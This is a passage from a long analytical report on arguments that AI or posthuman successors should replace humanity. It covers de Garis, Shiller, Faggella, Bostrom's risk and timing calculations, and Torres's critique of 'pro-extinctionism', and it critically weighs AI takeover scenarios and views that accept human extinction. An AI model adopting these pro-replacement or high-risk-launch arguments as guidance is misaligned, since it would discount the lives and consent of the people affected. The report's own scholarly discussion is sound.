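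In a short 2008 conference paper, also titled *The Artilect War*, de Garis added a third group, the Cyborgs, who would want to turn themselves into artilects. He estimated that a brain processes about 10^16 bits a second and that an artilect the size of an asteroid could process 10^52, a trillion trillion trillion times as many. To a Cosmist, human concerns look "pathetic" by comparison. But processing speed is a poor measure of moral worth, because a person who thinks twice as fast as someone else doesn't have twice the right not to be hurt.

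In the same paper he predicted that the Terrans would try to exterminate the Cosmists while they still could, and that the war would kill billions of people. He got this figure by extending a trend in deaths from major wars since Napoleon, which is very weak evidence. But the moral problem he described doesn't depend on the figure. The Terrans would accuse the Cosmists of risking the lives of people who had not agreed to it, yet would themselves be prepared to kill millions to save billions.

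De Garis is easy to misquote because he wrote the arguments for all these groups, so a Cosmist slogan from one of his texts is not evidence that he wanted people to die. In 2001 he said that the prospect of building godlike creatures filled him with "religious awe" and that he was terrified of where it might lead. He said he felt "schizophrenic" about it, but he kept working towards artilects. When he asked his audiences to vote on whether to build artilects despite the risk, they usually split between 60/40 and 40/60, and he noticed that most people were as ambivalent as he was.

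The best-known private argument on the subject was between Larry Page, a founder of Google, and Elon Musk. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark wrote that Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and accused Musk of being "specieist" for treating silicon-based life as inferior. Walter Isaacson retold the story in his 2023 biography of Musk, in which Musk answers that yes, he is pro-human. The *New York Times* reported in December 2023 that the argument happened at Musk's birthday party in 2015, while Isaacson put it in 2013. Musk has also told the story himself, but Page doesn't seem to have published his own version, so his side comes from other people.

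The charge of being "speciesist" applies only to someone who denies other kinds of beings equal status. Page would have had a point if Musk had said that a conscious machine's pain doesn't matter because it happens in silicon. But in these accounts Musk was mostly worried that machines would destroy people, and people can defend themselves against a threat without considering it inferior.

### Shiller's case for stepping aside

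The philosopher Derek Shiller gave a much more careful argument for replacing humanity in the journal *Bioethics* in 2017. The argument of Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, goes roughly like this:

1. People will be able to build minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
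3. When people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those generations will be.
4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and they would support better lives if they went to artificial creatures instead of humans.
5. So once such creatures are possible, people should arrange for the human race to die out and leave the resources to them.

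Shiller ruled out force and suicide. He imagined each generation having fewer children, with the last humans enjoying the company of their artificial successors. He allowed that people might have a right to choose natural children, and said only that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent" thing to do as a species. In a footnote he described a stronger thesis as about as plausible as his own: that people should also wipe out all animal life on Earth to make room for artificial creatures.

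Shiller defended step 3 by comparing it with climate change. Most people think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for our own comfort. But a different climate policy would lead different couples to meet and have different children, so the people who suffered from the ruined climate would not have existed without the policy that ruined it. The policy would not leave them worse off than they would otherwise have been, so that can't be why it is wrong. Shiller concluded that the wrong must lie in choosing a future with less well-being, and that refusing to create better-off successors would be the same kind of choice.

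Another possible explanation of the climate case is that it is wrong to create a future in which people suffer badly, but not wrong to have children who will live good lives, even if other beings could live better ones. Shiller could answer that most victims of climate change will also have lives worth living, and many of us still think we would be wronging them. This reply makes step 3 harder to dismiss than it first looks, but it doesn't show that our reasons to create happiness are as strong as our reasons to prevent harm.

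He also answered three objections to replacing humans with artificial creatures. To the objection that struggle and imperfection make life better, he replied that engineers could give artificial creatures the most useful imperfections, and that it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had the ideal amount. To the objection that medicine could perfect humans instead, he replied that starting from scratch would probably still be easier, and that human bodies would still need farmland. To the objection that humanity adds to the world's diversity, he replied that artificial creatures could differ from one another far more than humans do.

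Shiller replied to the objection about diversity that a "token number" of humans could live on in small communities. If they used only a ten-thousandth of the world's resources, as humans do under policy C, their disappearance would add almost nothing to what the artificial creatures have. Step 4 may therefore be a reason for a much smaller human population, but it gives very little reason for extinction.

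In this report's terms, Shiller prefers extinction with successors, under certain conditions. He also wrote that readers who find the conclusion absurd could treat the argument as a *reductio* and look for a false assumption.

### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an American entrepreneur who founded the AI research firm Emerj, thinks only some successors to humanity would be acceptable. His essay "A Worthy Successor" (2023) describes a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that a person would gladly prefer that it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. His two main criteria are that the successor be conscious and that it have autopoiesis, a term from biology for a system that keeps producing itself. He uses the term to mean that the successor would keep growing, gaining new powers and discovering kinds of value that people can't imagine.

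A machine that turned the galaxy into paperclips would fail at least one of Faggella's two criteria, and he has warned that companies racing to build AI may produce something unworthy. But neither criterion requires kindness, so a conscious, endlessly inventive machine that killed everyone in its way could meet both. Faggella's definition also depends on what a person would "gladly" accept, so he might be glad to hand over the future to a machine that other people would fight.

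### Whether the machines would feel anything

Shiller's first step and Faggella's first criterion both require conscious machines. As with uploads, asking the machines would not settle whether they are conscious. Bostrom and Yudkowsky considered a machine that reasons like a person but has no experiences, and left open whether such a machine was possible and whether it would count morally.

Waiting unnecessarily is an easier mistake to correct than letting humanity die out. If the machines would have been conscious, waiting delays the happy future, but if people die out and the machines feel nothing, nobody is left to notice the mistake. Even someone who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the machines are conscious has a strong reason to wait.

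Shiller called this kind of doubt "very reasonable", but warned that it is a precarious position for anyone who thinks replacement is wrong in itself. Scientists may one day understand consciousness well enough to remove the doubt, but that would not settle whether replacement is wrong.

### Beings who do not exist yet

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that morality is about making existing people happy, not creating more happy people. On this view, a machine that nobody builds has lost nothing, and its possible happiness can't justify harming people who already exist. This is an objection to Shiller's third step, and also to taking resources from living people to create super-beneficiaries.

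Bostrom had taken a similar position on the creation of new minds. He wrote that the interests of existing persons should guide it, and that "we ought not to create new beings that are expected to harm" those interests. His fifth principle adds that people who create a being have some moral reason to choose the one expected to have the best life.

Taken strictly, Narveson's slogan implies that we have no reason to protect the climate for people alive two centuries from now, since the existence of almost all of them depends on our choices. Shulman and Bostrom thought that most people would reject the strict version for this reason, but that more might accept a weaker one that gives existing people some extra weight. The weaker version is enough to justify objecting to killing people to make room for machines, but not to prove that future minds count for nothing.

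The objection also applies only until somebody builds the machines, because their interests count once they exist. Nicholas Agar, who recommended refusing to upload, argued that this is a reason not to build them. If posthumans would have a stronger claim to everything we own, he reasoned, we can avoid the conflict by not creating them.

### Taking the human side

The British philosopher Bernard Williams objected to the idea that people have to justify their loyalty to humanity from a neutral point of view. In "The Human Prejudice", published in 2006 after his death, he denied that the universe has a point of view from which humans are either important or unimportant. He thought it was enough that we are important to ourselves. He also rejected the comparison between speciesism and racism. Racists usually felt they had to claim that their victims were stupid or dangerous, whereas "she is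 a human being" is a reason people use and understand without any further claim.

Williams imagined benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. If someone studied their arguments and found no mistake, Williams thought the right question would be "Which side are you on?" This is an objection to the step from "their lives would be better" to "so we should make way for them", and it applies even if all of Shiller's predictions about the machines are true.

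Shulman and Bostrom, who cite the essay, advised caution about loyalty to one's own kind, because people have used it to justify oppressing other races and abusing animals. If this loyalty rests on shared community instead of shared biology, it may also extend to machines. A digital assistant who has worked with a family for twenty years might be closer to them than a human stranger on another continent.

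Loyalty can justify a father feeding his own daughter before somebody else's, but not stealing the other child's dinner. Similarly, Williams's argument from loyalty is a good reason to refuse to be replaced, but it wouldn't excuse torturing conscious machines for fun.

In January 2024 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander discussed the quarrel between Page and Musk in his essay "Should the Future Be Human?" He thought he could agree with either man, depending on what the machines were like. In his optimistic story, they have hopes, factions, monuments and art that we might not understand, and they remember us fondly. In the pessimistic one, a single unconscious system turns everything into paperclips. He asked whether future machines would be conscious, whether they would be separate individuals, and whether they would care about art, science and philosophy.

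Some readers disputed the list. One argued that joy is good wherever it comes from, so machines without art would be no worse than people who prefer genre novels to great literature. Another replied that joy is only a sign that something good is happening, and that filling the universe with joy alone would be like filling it with pointing fingers. The disagreement affects Shiller's argument too, because he never says what well-being is, which engineers would have to know to build creatures with more of it.

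Alexander then supposed that the machines met all his conditions, and compared them with an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone on Earth. The aliens might be conscious, cultured and happier than we are, yet people would still want to fight. One reader distrusted this intuition because resistance usually makes sense as a way to discourage the next invader, and there would be no next invader if the event could happen only once. Others answered that a species would invite invasion if it were known to surrender to anyone happier than itself.

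The case for fighting rests on self-defense as well as deterrence. People may defend their lives against an attacker without proving that they would enjoy the rest of their lives more than he would. That right wouldn't cover a succession like Shiller's, in which people have fewer children and nobody attacks anyone. In that case, someone who wants humanity to continue has to rely on the loyalty to our species that Williams defends, or on the hope that a very rich world could spare a ten-thousandth of its resources for humans.

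## The number of future lives and the spread of intelligence

If people or their successors settle other stars, almost all the minds that will ever exist will live in the distant future. Singularity advocates have given two reasons to care whether this happens. One is that a settled galaxy could hold an enormous number of beings with good lives. The other is that intelligence is good in itself, so a universe full of it would be better than one containing only rock and gas.

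Writers often don't separate the welfare of future minds from the value of intelligence itself, because both usually support the same conclusion. They would support different conclusions about a galaxy full of machines that prove deep theorems but feel nothing. Someone who cares only about welfare would see nothing good in it, while someone who values intelligence for its own sake might admire it. The first person would value a galaxy of contented minds as intelligent as dogs more than the second would. Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument from welfare, and Ray Kurzweil made the clearest statement about the value of intelligence.

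### Lives lost per second

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began with suns "illuminating and heating empty rooms". Their energy could support people, so every second before anyone settles space costs lives that could have been good. He estimated this cost for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours:

1. The supercluster contains about 10^13 stars.
2. A planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform about 10^42 operations a second, so all the stars together could power 10^55.
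3. Simulating a human brain takes at most about 10^17 operations a second, so these computers could run 10^38 people at once.
4. If each life lasts a century, every century of delay costs 10^38 lives. A century has about 3 billion seconds, which makes the loss about 3 × 10^28 lives a second. Bostrom rounded this up to 10^29.

Some readers doubt that a simulated person is a person, so he repeated the calculation for people with biological bodies. If each star supported 10 billion people, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion lives. He said the exact numbers didn't matter, only that they were huge.

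Bostrom rejected the apparent conclusion that speeding up technology by one second would do more good than any charity. He argued that people can change the date of settlement only by years or decades, while galaxies last for billions of years. Suppose a settled future would last a billion years and be equally good throughout. A delay of 10 million years would lose 1 per cent of its value, the same amount gained by making the whole future one percentage point more likely. Bostrom therefore concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years, and that utilitarians should put safety far ahead of speed.

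The number of lives per second doesn't affect that comparison, because it multiplies both sides. Someone who finds 10^29 absurd can still accept that safety outweighs speed if they expect a long future. The number matters when someone compares preventing extinction with, say, preventing malaria, which is how later writers have mostly used the paper. As *Astronomical waste* points out, they usually apply the phrase to a future that never happens, while Bostrom applied it to one that is delayed.

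### If only existing people count

Bostrom also considered readers who see no loss when a possible person never comes to exist. If nobody alive in 2003 would live long enough to benefit from settling space, extinction would take about forty years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. He thought this loss was very serious but roughly as large as the losses from world poverty, hunger and disease, so these readers needn't make preventing extinction their top priority.

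He then argued that some people now alive might live that long. Because technological forecasts have a poor record, he thought it unreasonable to put the chance of a Singularity or a cure for ageing in our lifetimes below about 1 per cent. Even a 1 per cent chance of billions of years of excellent life could be enormously valuable if extra years don't lose value as they add up. A poor forecasting record is a good reason to avoid certainty, but it doesn't show that the chance of living for billions of years is as high as 1 per cent.

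Speed also matters to these readers, because anyone who dies of old age before the technology arrives will not benefit from it. Bostrom said they would have to weigh that risk against the risk of a catastrophe. He published numbers for this trade-off 23 years later.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that would either destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. The definition doesn't mention human beings, so under it human extinction would not be an existential catastrophe if humanity's successors flourished.

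Under Bostrom's classification, humanity can survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe. He used the word "crunch" for a future in which people live on but can never develop into posthumans. A world of eight billion healthy, contented people whose descendants live just as they do for a million years would be a crunch if something had permanently prevented them from becoming posthuman. Many people would call that future a success, and they can reject Bostrom's classification without being indifferent to extinction.

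However, the definition also covers some futures in which humanity has successors, including what Bostrom called "whimpers", in which a posthuman civilisation gradually loses almost everything we value. The huge economy he later described, with nobody in it who feels anything, would qualify.

He developed these ideas in a 2013 paper, "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority". He argued that supervolcanoes and other natural hazards are extremely unlikely to wipe us out in any given century, so most of the danger comes from human activity, especially future technology.

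### The universe wakes up

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil divided history into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology and DNA, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and "The Universe Wakes Up". In each epoch information takes a new form, such as genes, patterns of neurons or computer code. The fifth begins with the Singularity. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises matter and energy so that they can think.

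In *The technology of universal intelligence*, Kurzweil took up the purpose of life and answered that we would fill our region of the universe with our intelligence. He added, "I suppose you could say that's an end in itself." The remark dates from 2003 at the latest, since a blog post, *Ray Kurzweil on the purpose of life* (2003), reproduced it that December. He was less cautious in his 2005 book, where he wrote that the universe has the same purpose as our lives, which is to move towards greater intelligence and knowledge.

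In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, Kurzweil predicted that intelligence would overcome the "dumb forces of cosmology". He specified that he meant human intelligence, though not necessarily in biological form, so he did not see its spread as humanity's replacement by something foreign. None of these passages contains a call for living people to make way for it.

The spread of intelligence is harder to defend as good in itself. If intelligence means skill at reaching goals, a machine that turned the galaxy into computers to calculate digits of pi would have filled it with intelligence. Kurzweil would probably answer that he expects the matter to be conscious and creative, as the phrase "wakes up" suggests. But then the future would be good because of consciousness and creativity, not intelligence itself, and he accepts that no objective test can show whether something is conscious.

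### Testing the sums

In his calculation, Bostrom assumes that an extra good life is always good, however many there are already and whenever it is lived. He thought his conclusion would still hold if extra lives lost some value as their number grew, or if later lives counted somewhat less. But someone who agrees with Narveson that creating happy people is not a moral aim can leave all 10^29 lives out of the calculation.

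Bostrom's argument also assumes that these lives would be worth living. He called this a weak assumption, because a civilisation able to settle the stars could surely give its members tolerable lives. But it might not choose to, just as people keep billions of farm animals in misery when they could treat them far better. If the future contained miserable minds in numbers similar to Bostrom's, their total value would be as large as his but negative. His definition of existential catastrophe partly allows for this, since it would include such a future, but then keeping intelligent life going isn't enough to avoid one.

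David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputed the estimate of value in "High Risk, Low Reward" (2023). He pointed out that people can usually reduce the risk only for their own century. If the risk of extinction is 10 per cent in every century, humanity can expect about nine more centuries. Cutting this century's risk to 9 per cent raises that to 9.1, a gain of ten years, compared with 10 million years in Bostrom's calculation. Removing this century's risk would gain only one century, because the next would be as dangerous as before. So a person who thinks the world will always be very dangerous has less reason to expect an astronomical benefit from making it safer today.

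Much of Bostrom's figure is restored if the risk of extinction later falls. If it fell after this century to one in a million per century, humanity could expect to last about a million centuries, and cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would add about a million years to humanity's expected future. A civilisation spread over many stars might well be that safe, because no single virus or war could reach all of it. Some advocates also expect a friendly superintelligence to guard against other dangers. But these are further predictions, and the calculation is no more reliable than they are.

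In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) also questioned the estimates of risk, because many of them assume an intelligence explosion. Fast growth often stops. A famous 1960 model predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Research also tends to get harder as people make the easier discoveries. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Chips kept improving from 1971 to 2014 only because companies spent vastly more on research, as its productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad expects AI that tries to improve itself to meet the same difficulty.

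Thorstad's argument is persuasive against forecasts such as a model in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which intelligence approaches infinity after 18 months. It is weaker as a reason to think AI is safe. Chips kept improving for those 43 years, and machines that can do research could supply many more researchers. A superintelligence that took thirty years to build might also be as dangerous as one that took a month. His doubts matter in practice because he thinks belief in the Singularity has helped to move donations from global health to preventing existential catastrophes.

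### What the sums might excuse

Bostrom's 2013 paper contains a calculation that critics often quote. If Earth supports a billion people for another billion years, 10^16 people will live full lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 10^8 lives on average, a hundred times as many as saving a million people. By the same arithmetic, a government that believed killing a million people would achieve this reduction should apparently kill them.

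Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* compares this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager. If the possible loss is big enough, the reasoning goes, even a tiny chance of it outranks every present problem, however little evidence there is. The article's examples of neglected problems include biased search results, surveillance and the low pay of the workers who label data for AI.

In 2003 Bostrom wrote that for "standard utilitarians", reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". Quoting him without the words "standard utilitarians" turns a conditional claim into a command. He did not conclude that governments may kill people for the sake of the future. Even utilitarians have good reasons to refuse to kill in the example. No government could know that its killings would reduce the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, and a world whose governments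 reasoned like this would probably be more dangerous. Someone who believes that people have rights can refuse without calculating the effect on future lives.

The worry also applies to measures less extreme than murder. Current Affairs quotes a 2018 paper in which Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a collar of cameras and microphones that sends recordings to a monitoring station. He calculated that the scheme would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's income. He said he gave the tag an Orwellian name on purpose, as a reminder of how governments could misuse it. But if the alternative might be the loss of 10^16 lives, almost any loss of privacy looks small by comparison. Bostrom knew that such reasoning can go wrong. His "Pascal's Mugging" (2009) describes an unarmed mugger who gets Pascal's wallet by promising him a large enough reward.

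### The "ripples" passage

The sentence that critics most often hold against Bostrom comes from his 2002 paper. He was arguing that our instincts about danger come from disasters that humanity has survived, such as the two world wars, smallpox, the black plague and AIDS. He wrote that, "tragic as such events are to the people immediately affected", even the worst were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He meant that they had not significantly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness, or decided the long-term fate of the species.

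*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods's book *Calamity Theory* (2021), objects that on this scale neither a world war nor the enslavement of much of the world would count as existential. That is correct, and Bostrom similarly classifies genocide and permanent enslavement as "local terminal" risks, which destroy a people but not humanity.

Shortly before, he had also written that calling a risk endurable is "not to say that it is acceptable or not very serious", and gave the example of a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years, which he called extremely horrible. So the passage doesn't show that he thought the Holocaust acceptable or trivial, only that he was measuring disasters against the whole of human history. A reader may reasonably object to that measure, since the billions of people who lived afterwards don't lessen what a family murdered in 1943 lost.

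The claim about humanity's long-term fate is doubtful even by his own account. The Second World War produced the atomic bomb, whose first detonation he names two paragraphs later as the first human-made existential risk.

### The case for hurrying

In early 2026, Bostrom published *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which makes an argument that leaves out future generations completely. He was replying to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom wrote that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He compared humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation.

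His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Without it, people now alive can expect to live another 40 years on average. If the launch succeeds, the superintelligence cures ageing, and everyone then has the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which gives them another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

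People could also wait while researchers make the machine safer. The best waiting time, in years, is then

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk at the start and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ (1/40) before a successful launch and *m*₁ (1/1,400) after it. When the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once.

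Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and safety work cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, so that *r* is about 0.105. The bracket is then 1.074 and the best wait is about eight months, after which the risk is still 18.6 per cent. Waiting another year would cut the risk by about two percentage points, but 2.5 per cent of people in the model die each year, and most of them would have lived if the launch had come sooner.

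The waiting times in this table come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and assume the same rate of safety work. Each column after the second adds one assumption to the column before it.

| Risk at the start | Basic model | Future years count 3% less each year | Life after launch is twice as good | People are averse to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
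| 20% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | Launch now | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

The short waits depend on an unrealistically high death rate. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75 per cent of the world's population. The model's rate is more than three times as high because it spreads deaths evenly over people's lives, when most people die old. With the real death rate in the formula, the best wait in the 20 per cent case is roughly ten years instead of eight months.

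The best length of time to wait also depends on whose lives count. If the aim is to secure a good future lasting a billion years, as in the 2003 paper, and the risk and safety work are the same as before (20 per cent risk), the best wait is about 160 years, ignoring other dangers in the meantime. Everyone now alive would be dead by then.

In more elaborate models, Bostrom expected safety work to go fastest just after researchers have a working system to study, so a pause then would do more good than one now. He summed this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they can build the machine and then perhaps wait some months or a few years before releasing it fully. He also warned that a badly designed pause might drive the work underground or become a permanent ban, and said that his analysis did not by itself support any policy.

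Bostrom had already written in 2003 that people who care only about those now alive should put more weight on speed, so the paper is less of a reversal than it looks. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said that he wouldn't endorse this narrow viewpoint all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more complex view. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the argument mildly in *Import AI 445* (2026), as a case for pursuing superintelligence even at a "non-zero" risk to the species. In the paper's simplest model, a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read the paper as a case for accelerating AI and called that position abhorrent.

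Several commenters objected that the model leaves out what living people want. Jan Kulveit pointed out that they want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom answered that people also want their parents to live, which is a reason to hurry, and that governments in practice do far more for current citizens than for future ones. This describes governments fairly, but caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist. Another commenter noted that the model also leaves out futures worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the machine.

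A model based on average years also ignores how those years are shared out. Bostrom allowed in a footnote that the risk could stand for the fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. A launch certain to kill 96 of every 100 people and give the other four 1,400 years each would count as an improvement, because the average rises from 40 years to 56. The people who launched a superintelligence would also be deciding for everyone else, unlike heart patients, who decide about their own operations.

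## The charge that the advocates want humans to disappear

Some critics accuse the advocates of wanting humanity gone, which is more serious than the charge of taking risks with human lives. Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted this accusation in his *Plan to Singularity*. The philosopher Émile Torres has since made it more often and in more detail than anyone else. Torres used to be a longtermist, someone who thinks improving the very distant future is among the most important things people can do.

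Torres directs the charge even at people who campaign against human extinction. In Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, published in April 2024, Torres argued roughly as follows:

1. When most people say "humanity", they mean *Homo sapiens*.
2. Transhumanists and longtermists also count any posthuman descendants that have certain capacities, such as consciousness.
3. So if posthumans replaced *Homo sapiens*, "human extinction" in their sense would not have happened.
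4. They also think it is very important to create posthumans.
5. Posthumans who ran the world would have little reason to keep an inferior species, so *Homo sapiens* would be pushed aside and would probably die out.
6. People who say they want to prevent human extinction are therefore working to bring it about.

The texts support steps 2 and 3. In "The Case for Strong Longtermism" (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count as human any descendants "with at least comparable moral status", even non-biological ones. Toby Ord uses "humanity" in a similarly wide sense in *The Precipice* (2020). Torres quotes him as writing that "forever preserving humanity as it now is may also squander our legacy", so Ord prefers a future in which people change.

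Torres calls this redefinition "sneaky". That seems unfair to authors who print their definition in the book or paper that relies on it, but public campaigns rarely do the same. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a single sentence about "the risk of extinction from AI" that did not define extinction. An ordinary reader would have taken it to mean the death of everyone they know. Most of the signatories probably had that in mind too, because a machine that kills everyone and cares about nothing would end humanity in either sense, and the two senses differ only when good successors replace humans.

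Step 5 is Torres's own prediction. It may be right, but step 6 treats it as the other side's plan. Suppose a mayor builds a bypass, and the shops in a village close because nobody drives through any more. The shopkeepers can blame her for failing to foresee the closures, but they can't say she wanted them. If they showed her the traffic forecast and she went ahead anyway, they could say she accepted the closures.

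### Terminal, final and normative extinction

Torres defined three kinds of extinction in Salon (2023). Terminal extinction happens when *Homo sapiens* dies out forever. It is also final extinction if we leave no successors. Normative extinction happens when we have successors who lack something that successors ought to have.

A virus that killed everyone and left no successors would cause both terminal and final extinction, while universal uploading would cause only terminal extinction. If a machine killed everyone to calculate digits of pi, the extinction would be terminal. Anyone who thinks our successors should be able to feel something would also call it normative.

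According to Torres, the movements in the TESCREAL bundle care only about final and normative extinction. The advocates disagree most about normative extinction, because each has a different list of what successors must have. For example, Daniel Faggella asks for consciousness and endless growth, while Yudkowsky also wants successors to care about one another.

None of the three definitions depends on how the species ends. Terminal extinction would have occurred whether everyone chose to upload or machines murdered everyone, though most people would think the difference matters far more than the shared label. Torres agrees that the manner matters, and in academic work defends, with some qualifications, the view that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it causes. On this view, nothing bad would have happened if everyone freely decided not to have children.

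On that view, it is hard to see why indifference to terminal extinction should be a fault in itself, so the charge has to depend on force. Torres argues in the 2024 article that most of the pessimists and environmentalists who want humanity to end insist that this must be voluntary, whereas the accelerationist view is "perfectly compatible" with a violent takeover. This is a fair complaint about an author who looks forward to machine rule and never mentions consent, but a view can be compatible with violence without recommending it.

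### Who counts as a pro-extinctionist

*Call for Abstracts* (Torres, 2025), an invitation to write for a journal's special issue, defined "Silicon Valley pro-extinctionism" as the view that artificial general intelligence or some other posthuman "ought to replace our species". In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres wrote that many of the people he describes this way would "vehemently reject" the label, but that they are as set on eliminating *Homo sapiens* as the efilists, who think all sentient life should end.

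The definition is clear, and the word "ought" means that a forecast isn't enough. Torres doesn't always apply it that strictly. In the 2024 article, Torres calls Elon Musk an extinctionist because his company Neuralink wants to connect brains to AI, which Torres expects to lead to a world where posthumans marginalise everybody else. Torres thinks Musk's only major disagreement with Larry Page is over what should replace us. But a person with a brain implant is still *Homo sapiens*, and somebody could want implants so that people can keep up with machines. Musk fits the definition only if he thinks posthumans should take our place, and his support for implants doesn't show that.

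The same article quotes the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who said that in the long run "humans will not remain the crown of creation" and that "that's okay". In these remarks he predicts that humans will lose their top position and accepts it, but he does not predict that they will die out or say that he wants them to.

The article also says Page "has argued" that the rise of digital life is natural and desirable, and that things would almost certainly turn out well if people left digital minds free. But the wording comes from Max Tegmark's summary, in *Life 3.0*, of Page's side of his quarrel with Musk. The summary may be accurate, but it is evidence of what Tegmark remembered.

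### The review of Yudkowsky and Soares

Torres made the most detailed version of the charge in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a Truthdig review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Torres called Yudkowsky and Nate Soares "no friends of humanity" and argued that their book hides what they really want. Torres's main claims were that Yudkowsky and Soares want to build superintelligence as soon as they can control it, and that they don't care whether *Homo sapiens* survives once it exists.

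Torres supported the first claim with a footnote from a 2024 report by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which says that never building smarter-than-human systems would be "tragic" and that humanity should build them "only once we know how to do so safely". The footnote does show that Yudkowsky and Soares don't want a permanent ban, though the book's title could easily give that impression. But Torres also wrote that they want superintelligence "as quickly as possible", which the footnote doesn't support. It says "someday", and Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty to stop the most advanced research in every country.

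The evidence for the second claim comes mostly from conversations. In late 2024 Yudkowsky told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he wasn't worried about being replaced by a better organism, but was "concerned that the organism won't be better." In another conversation he described a happy future of "beings of light" having fun in computers powered by the sun. He wondered whether people might have enough sentiment to "clear all the humans off the Earth" and keep the planet as a park.

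Torres read Yudkowsky's remark about the park as a callous proposal to get rid of people. I think Torres misread it, because the alternative Yudkowsky had just mentioned was taking the sun apart, and the people in his sentence care enough about the Earth to preserve it. They could leave the planet without dying. But Yudkowsky also asked whether "humans in their present form" should be around together at all. There is good reason to think he doesn't hope that ordinary families will still be living on Earth in ten thousand years.

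His remarks about children are better evidence for Torres. He accepted the case for letting a living person choose eternal youth without a better brain. But he had "basic moral questions" about whether people should have ordinary children once they could have transhuman ones, and compared having an ordinary child then to deliberately having "a very crippled child". If everyone came to share his doubts, nobody would have to die, but the people already alive would be the last unmodified humans. In Torres's terms, this would eventually lead to terminal extinction, though the last generation might take a long time to die out.

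These passages support the claim that Yudkowsky doesn't regard the survival of the species as a goal in itself, but not the claim that he is indifferent to what happens to people. Someone can be horrified by the thought of a machine killing eight billion people and still be content for human descendants to become something other than human.

Torres concluded that an uncontrollable superintelligence would kill us and a controllable one would bring about a future with no place for us, and therefore wants a permanent ban. Torres also denies that control is possible, quoting the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares guaranteeing the safety of a machine that keeps rewriting itself to building a perpetual motion machine. Torres and the two men under review would want governments to do much the same thing for the next few decades, but they would disagree if somebody found a convincing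 way to make superintelligence safe.

### What Yudkowsky said he would trade

The most damaging quotation in the review comes from an exchange between Yudkowsky and Faggella. The likely recording is The Trajectory's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an episode of Faggella's podcast from January 2025 about enhancing human beings as a safer route to advanced AI. As Truthdig quotes him, with an ellipsis in the middle, Yudkowsky said that he "would ultimately make that trade-off" of all humanity for godlike superintelligences. He attached several conditions:

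- Sacrificing humanity would have to be the only way to get such beings.
- It would have to be a reliable way.
- The superintelligences would have to care about one another, be aware of the world and have fun.

He also said that this isn't the trade-off people face, which Torres reports.

No company could make an offer today that meets the conditions. If its engineers saw an 80 per cent chance that their machines would turn out caring and happy, the method wouldn't be reliable. If waiting sixty years could produce the same machines with everybody still alive, killing people wouldn't be the only way. So the remark is not a plan, and it doesn't conflict with his campaign for a halt.

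Yudkowsky's answer, though hypothetical, shows that he would choose a universe with wonderful machine minds and no people over one with people and no such minds. Many people would refuse, even if every condition were met. He also spoke of sacrifice, which suggests that living people would die. On this point, his answer goes further than the proposal of Derek Shiller, who argued openly for replacing humanity but ruled out force and wanted people to have fewer children instead.

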